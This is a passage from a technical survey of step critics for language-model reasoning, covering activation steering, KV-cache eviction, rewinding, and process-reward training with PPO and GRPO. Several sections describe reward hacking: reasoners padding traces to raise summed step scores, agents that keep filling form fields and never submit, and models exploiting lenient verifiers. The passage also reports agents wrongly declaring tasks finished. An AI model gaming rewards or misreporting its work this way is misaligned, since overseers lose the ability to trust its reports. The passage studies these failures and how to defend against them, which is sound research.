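| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 86.0% | 85.5% | 85.7% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 56.1% | 57.3% | 59.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 56.2% | 54.8% | 54.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4b, MATH-500 | 61.4% | 64.6% | 56.6% | 64.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4b, GSM8K | 89.9% | 91.3% | 90.0% | 91.3% |
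| Gemma-4-E4b, HumanEval | 56.0% | 46.3% | 51.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4b, MBPP | 58.7% | 55.7% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

MAGS improved on the unsteered model every time, but most of the gains were small. With MAGS, Llama solved 26 more problems on MATH-500, 9 more of the 1,319 on GSM8K and 7 more of the 164 on HumanEval. The 95% confidence intervals with and without MAGS overlap in all eight rows. Overlap does not rule out a real gain, especially since both versions answered the same problems and MAGS did better every time.

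The largest gain comes from the best of six MAGS settings that Li and colleagues tried on MATH-500. Llama scored between 49.2% and 53.0% across the six. All six beat the unsteered model, but four fell below the 50.6% that Angular Steering reached at its own best setting. A poor choice of settings hurt MAGS much less than the two fixed methods, whose accuracy fell to about 21% at some settings.

The researchers used MAGS with GPT-OSS-20B to generate molecules, written as text strings, that should bind to a target protein. MAGS raised the share of valid strings from 50.4% to 54.8% and slightly strengthened the predicted binding. Inference-Time Intervention produced more valid strings (57.8%), but its predicted binding was weaker than the unsteered model's.

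### A readable signal that gave no control

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tested the idea behind this kind of steering in a model small enough to examine thoroughly. They built a task called ChainSearch from the numbers round of the game show *Countdown*. The model gets six numbers and has to combine them to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. It writes out each calculation and the numbers that remain, and writes "BACK" when it abandons an attempt.

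The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and 3 million parameters from scratch on these traces, and it solved 71% of new problems. They labelled each point in a trace by whether the remaining numbers could still reach the target and by whether the final answer was right. The first label resembles value, but a program can compute it from the numbers without rollouts.

Some of the labels may be wrong. The paper describes 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as a dead end for the target 425, but 450 − 3 × 10 + 50 / 10 = 425. Similar mistakes in the data would weaken the results for the first label but would not affect the results for final answers.

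Linear probes could predict correctness from the model's activations, with an AUROC that was above 0.5 early in the trace and reached about 0.94 by the end. The researchers then looked for steering directions in three ways: using the probe's weights, subtracting the average activation for wrong cases from the average for right ones, and directly optimising a vector to make the right final answer more likely.

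None of these directions consistently helped. When the researchers steered all 22 available heads along the probe directions, 3 of 256 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. Among the attention-head settings they compared, no more than 5 answers improved, with 3 or 4 others getting worse. Choosing heads by how well they separated right from wrong cases worked no better than choosing them at random, and reversing the direction made no consistent difference. Steering at more points in the trace mostly increased the number of answers that got worse.

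At the model's usual accuracy, about 74 of the 256 answers would have been wrong and 182 right. Steering all the heads therefore corrected about 4% of the wrong answers and made about 4% of the right ones wrong. One would expect such similar rates if steering disturbed the model without pushing it towards correct answers.

The optimised vector's failure does not rule out a vector that would improve the model's intermediate calculations. This failure seems the hardest to explain, since the vector was trained directly for right answers. But the training kept the model's original trace fixed and changed only the probability of the final expression, so it did not reward better intermediate calculations.

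### Steering that starts a derivation

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, also steered along a correctness direction, with much larger gains. They told models to answer directly, without an explanation, and recorded each head's output at the last token of the prompt. A head's direction θ is the difference between its average output before right answers and before wrong ones, scaled to length one. As the model writes, a program always adds

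ασθ

to the outputs of eight chosen heads, where σ is the head's normal variation along θ and α is the strength. There is no threshold and no score for individual steps.

The method chooses heads by their effect on the model's first word. Llama's right answers tended to begin with "To" and its wrong ones with a dollar sign. The method estimates how strongly each head would push the model towards the openings of right answers, and picks the heads with the highest estimates from the last few layers. Steering then leads the model to write "To find the total…" and work through the problem.

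| Model, on GSM8K | Direct answer | With COMPASS | Asked to reason in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2% | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 49.4% | 88.0% | 96.1% |

The controls show that both the direction and the choice of heads matter. In this comparison, Llama scored 40.8% on MATH-500 without steering and 45.0% with COMPASS. Steering random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and steering in a random direction gave 39.7%. On GSM8K, Llama scored 65.0% without steering. Steering a single head was enough to raise this to 75.1%, while reversing the direction lowered it to 46.8%.

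These results don't show that steering can repair a faulty step. In the pens problem, COMPASS might turn an immediate "$8" into a short derivation, but it would not detect a wrong percentage in Step 3 of that derivation. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning gives similar or better accuracy in most cases, so the main benefit of steering is shorter output. Dutta and colleagues do not report results for steering a model that is already reasoning in steps, which is when a step critic would be used.

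### Why the results differ

Model size may explain part of the difference. A model with billions of parameters can often solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so a small intervention may be enough to bring out an ability it already has. COMPASS depends on such an ability, because its models could already derive answers when asked. The ChainSearch model has only four layers and one narrow skill, so steering has less to bring out. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Jia and Mu also found that probe directions did not reliably control Gemma-2-9B, a model about 3,000 times as large.

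A more readable signal also does not necessarily lead to better control. The ChainSearch probes reached a far higher AUROC than the 0.65 that distinguished the stronger heads in MAGS, although the tasks and measurements differ. In the COMPASS experiments, steering the heads that best revealed correctness reduced Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 to 23.6%. A head can reflect that a solution is going well without strongly influencing what the model writes next.

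Correcting only when a score crosses a threshold may help MAGS. Fixed steering lowered Gemma's HumanEval score by 4 to 10 points while MAGS raised it, and frequent steering did the most damage in ChainSearch. However, Inference-Time Intervention and COMPASS are always on, and Inference-Time Intervention almost matched MAGS on both of Gemma's mathematics tests. MAGS also differs from the ChainSearch methods because it removes part of a head's output instead of adding a fixed vector. Li and colleagues varied the number of heads and the strength of the correction but did not test MAGS without its threshold, so it is unknown how much the threshold contributes.

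The ChainSearch tests were small but could have detected a large benefit. A gain of 5.2 points, as MAGS achieved on MATH-500, would have meant about 13 more right answers out of 256, but the best attention-head setting gained only about two. A gain of 0.7 points, as on GSM8K, would have been too small to detect. Nwadike and colleagues also chose their settings on separate validation problems, so their result is less likely to be due to luck than the best of six scores on MATH-500.

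ChainSearch would be a good test for MAGS because a program can identify which calculation leads to a dead end. Researchers could check whether the proximity score rises at that calculation, then compare correcting the output only there with correcting it at every token.

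## Using the scores to decide what stays in memory

An attention bias leaves a doubtful step in place and makes the reasoner read it less. A program can also remove the step from memory, but "memory" can mean three different things for a language model:

- **The KV cache** holds the keys and values of earlier tokens. If a program deletes the entries for Step 3 of the pens problem, the reasoner can no longer attend to that step, even if the words still appear on a user's screen.
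- **The written context** is the text the reasoner works from. A program that cuts Step 3 out of the text also has to recompute the cache entries for everything after it.
- **Notes between tasks** are short texts that a program saves after one task and adds to the prompt of a later one, such as "check a percentage by working out a quarter first".

### Deleting a step from the cache

In the earlier attention example, Step 3 had a weight of 0.58, while Step 2 and the question had 0.21 each. As the bias on Step 3 goes to minus infinity, its weight falls to zero and every other weight wᵢ becomes

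wᵢ / (1 − w₃)

which gives Step 2 and the question 0.50 each. *PeekKV* (2026) derives the same formula for evicting an entry, meaning deleting it from the cache.

Eviction is harder to undo than a bias. A program can remove a bias at the next token if the critic changes its estimate, but *KV-Rescue* (2026) notes that a model cannot use an evicted entry again without recomputing or retrieving it. If the critic had wrongly rejected Step 2, the reasoner would have to work out the $12 again.

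Evicting Step 3 can also come too late, because the stored states of Step 4 already carry traces of it. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such traces with long texts that gave two different numbers for the same key. A program had to erase the earlier number after the model had read the whole text. Deleting only that number's cache entries could fail completely, and telling the model to ignore the number was also unreliable.

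The exact solution is to recompute every token after the deleted passage. Rebuilding L tokens that follow p earlier ones takes

Lp + L(L + 1)/2

attention comparisons per head. If a wrong step of 50 tokens has 1,000 tokens before it and 10,000 after it, this comes to about 60 million. KVEraser instead replaces the 50 deleted entries with learned ones that offset the traces in later tokens, which takes about 51,000.

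KVEraser was nearly perfect on the number test for texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Full recomputation was more accurate on long documents with misleading passages, but it took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long. KVEraser relies on another system to find the passage to erase, so the critic would have to do that. Li and colleagues did not test the method on a model's own reasoning steps.

### Removing steps that the reasoner no longer uses

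In *Think Clearly*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) remove redundant steps from the cache to make a model more accurate. They noticed that traces with wrong answers often contained repeated or abandoned attempts, which might distract the model.

Every 100 or 200 tokens, a program inserts an instruction telling the model that time is up and that it should summarise in one sentence. The instruction ends with the marker that normally closes the model's thinking. The program records the attention weights from this marker to each earlier token. A step's score is the average of these weights over the step's tokens and the attention heads.

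The program then evicts a fixed number of tokens, starting with the lowest-scoring step. If it has to remove 12 tokens and that step has 10, it deletes the whole step and two tokens from the next-lowest-scoring step, choosing the two with the lowest scores. It then removes the inserted instruction and lets the model continue.

Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 63.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and from 52.6% to 55.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Qwen model's average cache shrank by only 3%, so the method saved little memory.

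The evidence for the larger gain is weak. Over nine tenths of the gain came from three small competition benchmarks, on which the model solved ten more problems in total. Evicting tokens at random also raised accuracy on AIME 2025, from 23.3% to 33.3%, compared with 36.7% for the full method. Random eviction made no difference on AIME 2024. Some of the benefit may therefore come from chance or from eviction itself.

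A wrong step that the reasoner still relies on would probably stay in memory. In the pens problem, a summary that gives the pens' cost as $8 depends on the wrong discount, so the marker might attend strongly to Step 3.

### Importance and redundancy

Attention alone is a poor guide to what should stay in memory when a model repeats itself, because repeated text tends to attract attention. *R-KV* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trace that repeatedly concludes that three students are leaving early. An older attention-based method kept many of the copies.

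R-KV gives each token a joint score,

Z = λI − (1 − λ)R

where I is importance, measured by the attention the token receives from the most recent tokens. R is redundancy, measured by how similar the token's key is to the other keys in the cache. The most recent of several similar tokens are partly exempt from the penalty. After every 128 new tokens, the program keeps the tokens with the highest scores.

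Cai and colleagues set λ to 0.1. Suppose two tokens both have an importance of 0.02, but one has a redundancy of 0.001 and the other 0.004. Their scores are 0.0011 and −0.0016, so the program would evict the more repetitive one first.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, R-KV matched the full cache's accuracy while keeping 34% of the cache on MATH-500 and 10% on AIME 2024. Keeping 16% on AIME gave 105% of the full cache's accuracy. If the reasoner had written "25% of 12 is 4" several times, R-KV would tend to delete the older copies and keep the latest, which contains the same error.

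In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) question whether such scores help at all. Their method always keeps the prompt and evicts other tokens at random, separately in each attention head. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B with the cache cut to about a quarter. TriAttention, the strongest score-based method they tested, predicts how much attention each token will receive later.

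| Cache | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 93.9% | 56.2% | 64.2% |
| R-KV | 81.0% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| TriAttention | 86.4% | 53.3% | 59.2% |
| Random, prompt kept | 87.4% | 53.0% | 61.0% |

Random eviction scored only 45.9% on MATH-500 when it could also remove tokens from the prompt. Losing random parts of the reasoning did far less damage than losing the question, probably because the model restates what it still needs and each attention head holds its own copy of each token.

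The same duplication would make errors hard to remove. After Step 4, the wrong discount appears in both "25% of 12 is 4" and "12 − 4 = 8", so a critic that evicted only Step 3 would leave it in Step 4.

No eviction method beat the full cache in any of the 15 combinations of model and task in Wang and colleagues' main table. Those methods removed far more of the cache than *Think Clearly* did, so the results do not rule out a benefit from light pruning.

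### When deleting steps does harm

In *StepKV*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching for information. Each step contains a thought, an action such as a search, and the result. They tried removing the previous step, the step before that, or everything except the last two steps from the cache. Every removal made the answers less accurate, and removing the previous step lowered accuracy the most.

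These experiments chose steps by position rather than quality, so they do not show that removing a wrong step is harmful. A mathematics trace often repeats its intermediate results, but an agent's step may contain a search result that appears nowhere else, so a critic for agents would need to delete steps more conservatively.

StepKV's own method scores each completed step:

step score = validity + new evidence − λ × repeated action

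The validity term is 1 if the search returned something usable and 0 if it returned an error or nothing. The new-evidence term is high when the step's text overlaps little with earlier steps, and the last term penalises repeated searches. A step gets more credit if later results overlap with its own. The program adds the step score to each token's attention score and keeps the tokens with the highest totals.

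On HotpotQA, which requires facts from several documents, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 26.4% of questions exactly right with the full cache. With half the cache, it scored 23.2% with StepKV and 12.0% with H2O, which ranks tokens by accumulated attention. With a fifth of the cache, it scored 18.1% with StepKV and 1.5% with H2O. On BrowseComp-Plus, where histories can exceed 100,000 tokens, StepKV beat the full cache, so selective removal may help when a history is very long.

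The timing of a memory error matters too. *RoCoKV* (Behnam, Sobhani and colleagues, 2026) examined a method that estimates which cached tokens should receive attention and reads only those. The paper compared the method's choices with the tokens that actually scored highest at each generation step on AIME 2025.

The selection errors were about the same size whether the model was certain or uncertain about its next token. But they changed its most likely next token 1.4% of the time when it was most certain and 65% of the time when it was least certain.

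RoCoKV reads more of the cache when the model is uncertain, and also penalises tokens that resemble recent text. Reading an average of 128 tokens at a time, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 80.0% on MATH-500. It scored 9.2% without the adjustment for uncertainty and 5.8% when the adjustment was reversed.

RoCoKV measures uncertainty by how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, which doesn't show whether the model is correct. A model that confidently wrote "25% of 12 is 4" would get a smaller share of the cache just when it needed to look back. But the entries stay in the cache while the model writes, so it can still read them later.

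### Usefulness is not correctness

The scores in these methods estimate what the reasoner will need or can do without, so they are closer to measuring causal importance than correctness. StepKV's validity term is the closest to a quality check, but it would still give the maximum score to a search result containing a false fact.

Learned scores can have the same gap. *ForesightKV* (2026) trains a scorer with a reward based on how much evictions worsen the model's predictions of later tokens. If those tokens include "12 − 4", deleting the incorrect Step 3 could make them harder to predict, so training might favour keeping the error.

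*Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) measured attention from the final answer to the steps in Qwen3-8B's solutions to AIME problems. Informative steps received an average of 0.0065, compared with 0.0033 for repetitive steps and 0.0021 for irrelevant ones. None of these categories means that a step is wrong. Using attention to filter the trace improved the performance of a separate detector of false answers. Filtering might therefore help a critic even if the reasoner keeps its full memory.

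### Removing a step because it is wrong

A wrong step is easiest to remove before the model generates anything after it. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) adds a small set of weights that lets the reasoner's own network accept or reject each new step. After a rejection, the reasoner tries again from the unchanged earlier text. No later tokens depend on the rejected step, so discarding it removes its influence completely. The method limits both the attempts at each step and the total rejections.

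This raised average accuracy by 5.4 to 10.1 points across three reasoning models and five mathematics benchmarks, and the models generated 1.21 to 1.40 times as many tokens. The gain comes from both the fresh attempt and the clean context. Kwon and colleagues also correct each step before the reasoner continues, but they use a separate verifier.

Keeping mistakes out of the context probably matters for some models, given Sinha and colleagues' findings on earlier errors. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B remained much less accurate after a wrong draft even when it had correctly judged the draft wrong. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered in the same situation, so deleting mistakes may matter less for them.

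When an error is discovered later, a program can rewind the context to the last sound step. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) trains models to choose whether to continue, finish or backtrack. During training, an exact checker for each task identifies failed branches. In use, the model outputs the step to return to, and a program removes everything after that step from the context.

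With the failed branch gone, the model may repeat the same mistake, so one version of the method inserts a short record of what went wrong. After a rewind to Step 2 of the pens problem, the record might be "the discount was miscalculated", which leaves out the wrong number.

The full method solved 17 to 18 percentage points more of the small Sudoku puzzles and 13 points more of the block-stacking problems than training only on correct solutions. These gains come from the whole training process, including the examples of failure, so they do not measure the effect of deletion alone.

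Agents can also change files or databases, and rewinding the text does not undo those changes. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the workspace to the same checkpoint and adds a memory of the failure. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for returning to an earlier state while keeping a lesson about what went wrong.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when an agent's history doesn't match the actual state of its task. They saved 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a task such as a weekly plan. Two other models then took over with different versions of the history, while the wrong value stayed in the task. For up to three unfinished entries, the researchers measured the share that the models got right.

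| History | Entries completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Original record | 50% |
| Original record and an empty note | 51% |
| Original record and a note with the correct value | 66% |
| Record rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The rewritten record also contained the correct value, but implied nothing was left to fix. The two edits differed in other ways too, such as who appeared to be speaking, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the false claim. It does show that making a history look free of mistakes can be worse than leaving the mistake visible.

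A written solution can have a similar mismatch. If a program replaced Step 3 with "25% of 12 is 3" but kept "12 − 4 = 8", the answer would still be wrong. Rewinding to Step 2 avoids this because it removes Step 3 and every step after it.

### Notes between tasks

A system can use a critic's judgement beyond a single trace by saving it as notes. In *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn and colleagues had a language model attempt a task and receive a verdict on the result from the environment, a program or another model. After a failure, the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, and a program added this reflection to the prompt for the next attempt without changing the model's weights.

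For programming tasks, Reflexion had the model write its own tests, so a wrong program that passed them could end the process too early. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, 16.3% of the passing programs were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) carries lessons over to different tasks. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the right answer. The system then extracts useful strategies from apparent successes and warnings from apparent failures. When a new task arrives, the system searches for strategies and warnings from similar tasks and adds them to the prompt.

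A wrong verdict can therefore affect many later tasks. If the judge accepted $8 for the pens, the system might save a faulty discount calculation as a successful strategy. If the judge rejected a correct $9, the system might save a warning against a sound method. Some wrong verdicts would do little harm, because a general note such as "find the number of packs first" is good advice even if it comes from a failed solution.

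Bad notes become more common as tasks get harder. Suppose a judge is right about 80% of successful runs and 80% of failed runs. If the agent succeeds on half of its tasks, 80% of the runs the judge accepts are real successes. If it succeeds on only a fifth, half of the strategies saved as "successful" come from failed runs.

An agent's report that it has finished may be an even weaker basis for a note. Agents declared 1,074 tasks done in the runs that Pakhomov and colleagues took their situations from. In 393 of these tasks (37%), the plan still contained a wrong value that the agent's record had confirmed as set.

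## Using the scores to train the reasoner

Training the reasoner with step scores as rewards changes its weights, so the scores, including the critic's mistakes, can affect everything the model writes afterwards. A saved note helps only when a program adds it to the prompt.

### One reward for many steps

Reinforcement learning usually gives a trace a single reward, based on its final answer. Like any outcome score, this reward does not show which step was at fault. Minsky described this difficulty, known as the credit assignment problem, in 1961.

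A training algorithm converts rewards into an advantage for each token, then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. Two common algorithms calculate the advantage differently.

Actor-critic training adds a value model, a critic that learns alongside the reasoner to predict the value of each partial trace. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is the best-known version for language models. If each step counts as one action, the advantage of step t is

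Aₜ = Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ [rₜ₊ₖ + γV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ₊ₖ₋₁)]

where the sum runs from k = 0 to the end of the trace. The reward r is zero until the last step, and the value after the trace ends counts as zero. The factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and is 1 in the example below.

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the calculation relies on the value model. At λ = 0, the advantage of every step before the last is its estimated progress. At λ = 1, it is the final reward minus the estimated value before the step. Lower settings usually make the advantages less noisy but let the value model's errors distort them.

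GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has no value model. The reasoner writes a group of traces for the same problem, and trace i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in the trace shares this number. The table shows both methods for the pens trace, using the earlier values and assuming the trace ends at Step 4. For GRPO, seven of the ten traces in the group are right.

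| Step | PPO, λ = 0 | PPO, λ = 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 18 / 3 = 6 packs | +0.10 | −0.70 | −1.53 |
| 2. 6 × 2 = 12 dollars | +0.10 | −0.80 | −1.53 |
| 3. 25% of 12 is 4 | −0.70 | −0.90 | −1.53 |
| 4. 12 − 4 = 8 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −1.53 |

GRPO penalises the sound steps in this trace as much as the wrong one, but the other traces in the group can offset this. If all ten traces begin with Steps 1 and 2, the seven right ones reinforce those steps by 0.65 each, which cancels the penalties from the three wrong ones. The wrong percentage appears only in wrong traces, so training makes it less likely. GRPO can therefore assign credit by comparing traces, but it needs enough of them to distinguish the steps that affect the outcome from the rest.

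The comparison fails when every trace in a group gets the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. If the reasoner succeeds with probability p and the group has G traces, the chance that all the rewards are equal is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With p = 0.05 and G = 8, it is about 66%. *VeriGate* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got no correct answers on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems in the harder DAPO-MATH set. One pass of GRPO training reduced these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

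### Why developers dropped critics

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that PPO's value model is often about as large as the reasoner, which adds substantial memory and computation. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, showed that GRPO could produce a strong reasoning model without a value model. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers then largely abandoned value models, citing memory use, simplicity and unreliable value estimates.

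DeepSeek-R1's developers tried process reward models (PRMs) and gave them up. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. Labels from models were not good enough, and human labelling did not scale. They also expected a learned PRM to lead to reward hacking, in which the reasoner raises its score without doing the task better. Retraining the PRM to prevent this would take more compute and complicate the process. They still considered PRMs useful for ranking solutions and guiding a search.

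The reward-hacking objection applies less to value models. When PRM scores are used as rewards, the reasoner is rewarded for raising them. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a value model only supplies a baseline and does not change the expected objective. This is fully true only at λ = 1, because at lower values, errors in the value model can bias the updates.

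### What brought value models back

Shan and colleagues argue that ordinary value models are inaccurate partly because they predict success in a single pass through the network, which may not be enough to tell whether a partial solution will succeed. They trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed reasoner. The larger models were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied sharply between repeats of the same training.

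As an alternative to an ordinary value model, Shan and colleagues use a generative one, which writes out its reasoning before rating the chance of success from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the reasoner's size and recent success rate, because the chance of success depends on which model continues the trace. GPT-5 estimated this chance poorly when it had too little information about the reasoner. Shan and colleagues therefore used GPT-5 only to teach the critic a style of reasoning, then trained the critic on the reasoner's actual results. On six mathematics benchmarks, this method produced better reasoners than training with an ordinary value model or with none. But the critic has to write text for every segment it scores, which takes much more computation than a single pass.

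Long tasks gave developers a more practical reason to return to value models. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, had used GRPO for earlier models but switched to PPO for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says the model's attempts were so long that the team split them into pieces, which were hard to average. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason for choosing PPO and adds that, during training, a value model can use information hidden from the reasoner, such as test results.

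*T1* (2026) first used GRPO to train a model for command-line tasks. The model solved 46 of 89 test tasks after 10 training steps and the same number after 20, so *T1* switched to PPO. Twenty steps is a short trial, and none of these three accounts isolates the effect of the value model.

Wei, Pu and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO more systematically, in over 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few traces, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. In mathematics, with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO matched PPO at 256 or 1,024 traces per update, depending on λ. It overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its value model. On long command-line tasks, PPO still did better at 512 traces and the two tied at 2,048, although the researchers trained each version only once.

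These results fit the developers' choices. When a single attempt takes hours or tens of thousands of tokens, generating a large group of attempts takes a lot of time or computation, and a value model can help the reasoner learn more from a few. Wei, Pu and colleagues also found that once GRPO had caught up, it reached similar accuracy with less computation.

Estimating progress with rollouts avoids training a value model but can use most of the training tokens. Singh, Chen and colleagues (*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, 2026) tested this method with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, sampling four continuations from each of five points in a solution. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher than with GRPO alone after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points lower after the same number of tokens. The continuations used 91% of the tokens, so in the equal-token comparison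 the method had made only 50 updates, compared with 584 for GRPO alone.

Singh and colleagues also tried a very simple value model that read the reasoner's hidden states. It needed no continuations and did about as well as GRPO with the same number of tokens. At equal training time, it scored 0.7 to 1.2 points lower than GRPO. The experiments used short solutions, and Wei, Pu and colleagues' results suggest that a value model helps more on long tasks.

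### How a reasoner exploits a critic

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards in a trace, so when the rewards are step scores, the reasoner can raise its total by writing more steps. If a PRM scores the steps of the incorrect pens trace at 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90, the total is 3.10. A correct four-step solution with 0.95 for each step gets 3.80. If the reasoner adds "18 is an even number" to the incorrect trace and gets another 0.95, its total rises to 4.05, which is higher than the correct solution's, and each further remark like this widens the gap.

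Agents can exploit step rewards in the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes web agents that keep filling in form fields and never submit the form. Giving step rewards only when the whole task succeeds prevents this, but then an untrained agent that always fails gets no reward. The guide recommends always rewarding valid actions and verified progress, but giving efficiency bonuses only when the task succeeds.

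Using the lowest step score as the reward for the whole trace removes the incentive to add remarks. The incorrect solution to the pens problem would get 0.30 however many true statements it contained, and the correct one would get 0.95. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes this rule for training, and many developers already use the minimum when a PRM ranks finished solutions.

Using the minimum step score also has weaknesses. A trace that only restated the question would have no weak step, so a critic that judges correctness might score it highly. *Stop Summation* also found that long, repetitive solutions could ruin training within five updates if a verifier wrongly marked them correct. In a separate account of the work, Cheng, Li and colleagues report that mixing in one tenth verifiable rewards, based on the final answer, largely controlled the reward hacking.

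Rewarding progress deals with useless remarks directly, since a remark that leaves the value unchanged earns nothing. The total is also limited, because the intermediate values cancel:

Σ [V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)] = V(s_T) − V(s₀)

Here s_T is the finished trace. In the pens problem, V(s₀) is 0.70, so the total cannot exceed 0.30, no matter how many steps the reasoner writes. A critic could still overestimate the value of a step, but if its estimates stay between 0 and 1, the reasoner cannot collect the same gain repeatedly.

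Progress rewards can still reduce accuracy if they are weighted too heavily. Singh and colleagues added them to GRPO's advantage with different weights. Low weights gave about the same accuracy as GRPO alone, but with a weight of 5, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% during training. The direction of the updates still matched a separate estimate of what would improve accuracy, so the researchers suspect that the model had over-optimised the step reward.

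### Making the critic harder to fool

In formal mathematics, software can check each step exactly. Lean, a program for writing and checking proofs, can identify the sound steps in an attempt and the first one that fails. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) turned these checks into step rewards for two theorem-proving models. Training with these rewards beat training on outcomes alone in most settings. Lean rejects invalid steps however convincing they look, but a valid step can still be useless.

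A critic that approves too much is a particular risk when there is no exact checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately flawed verifiers while an exact checker also scored every attempt. In every repeat of the experiment, training with one overly lenient verifier led to a lower true reward than training on exact rewards. PRMs could cause similar problems, since the one trained on PRM800K missed most of the wrong steps in long traces.

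DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from November 2025, writes proofs in ordinary language. A verifier reads each proof, describes any problems and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek first trained the verifier to match scores from human experts. But a verifier can match the experts' score for a flawed proof while inventing the flaws it reports.

They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier reported exist and justify its score. The verifier's reward then depended on both the accuracy of its score and the result of this check. The average quality of its analyses, as judged by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before.

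The verifier then supplied rewards for the model that writes the proofs. That model also assesses its own work, and about a quarter of its reward depends on this assessment. If its proof is wrong, it can earn 0.24 by describing the errors accurately, but it gets nothing for claiming the proof is perfect. This rewards the model for finding and fixing mistakes before it finishes.

As DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs improved, its developers ran many checks on the ones that were hard to judge and used the results to train the verifier further. The model reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The verifier scores whole proofs rather than single steps, but a step critic that explains its scores could have a similar check.

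### Limiting the influence of step scores

A developer can also keep an imperfect critic and restrict when its scores count. VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers. GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in the group is wrong, so VeriGate uses a PRM only in that case, and the PRM never overrides the answer key.

In such a group, each step gets credit for its own score and for those of all later steps in the trace:

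cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

where S is the last step. VeriGate then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, as GRPO does with whole traces. If the reasoner found a style that raised all these credits equally, the advantages would not change.

The problem with adding up scores remains. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones, so in the pens trace, scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90 produce credits of 3.10, 2.15, 1.20 and 0.90. Step 4 gets less credit than the wrong Step 3 because it comes last. Early steps also get more credit in longer traces. Using the PRM only for failed groups limits the problem.

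*VeriGate* reports average accuracy gains of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model across six mathematics benchmarks. It also found less reward hacking than when PRM scores replaced the answer key.

Another option is to compare step scores only among traces with the same outcome. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) centres the scores of wrong traces, so that a PRM's general tendency to score fluent but wrong solutions highly gives those traces no advantage. It reports consistent gains on several mathematics benchmarks.

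The weight on step scores can also change during training. In experiments with a video-editing agent, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found that with a fixed weight, the step reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent continued to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 kept the early guidance and lessened the problem.

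Credit for each step can also come from the reasoner itself. *GRPO-VPS* measures the probability the reasoner assigns to the correct answer at different points in its trace. This method requires an answer key but no separate critic.

### Asking a general-purpose model for step credit

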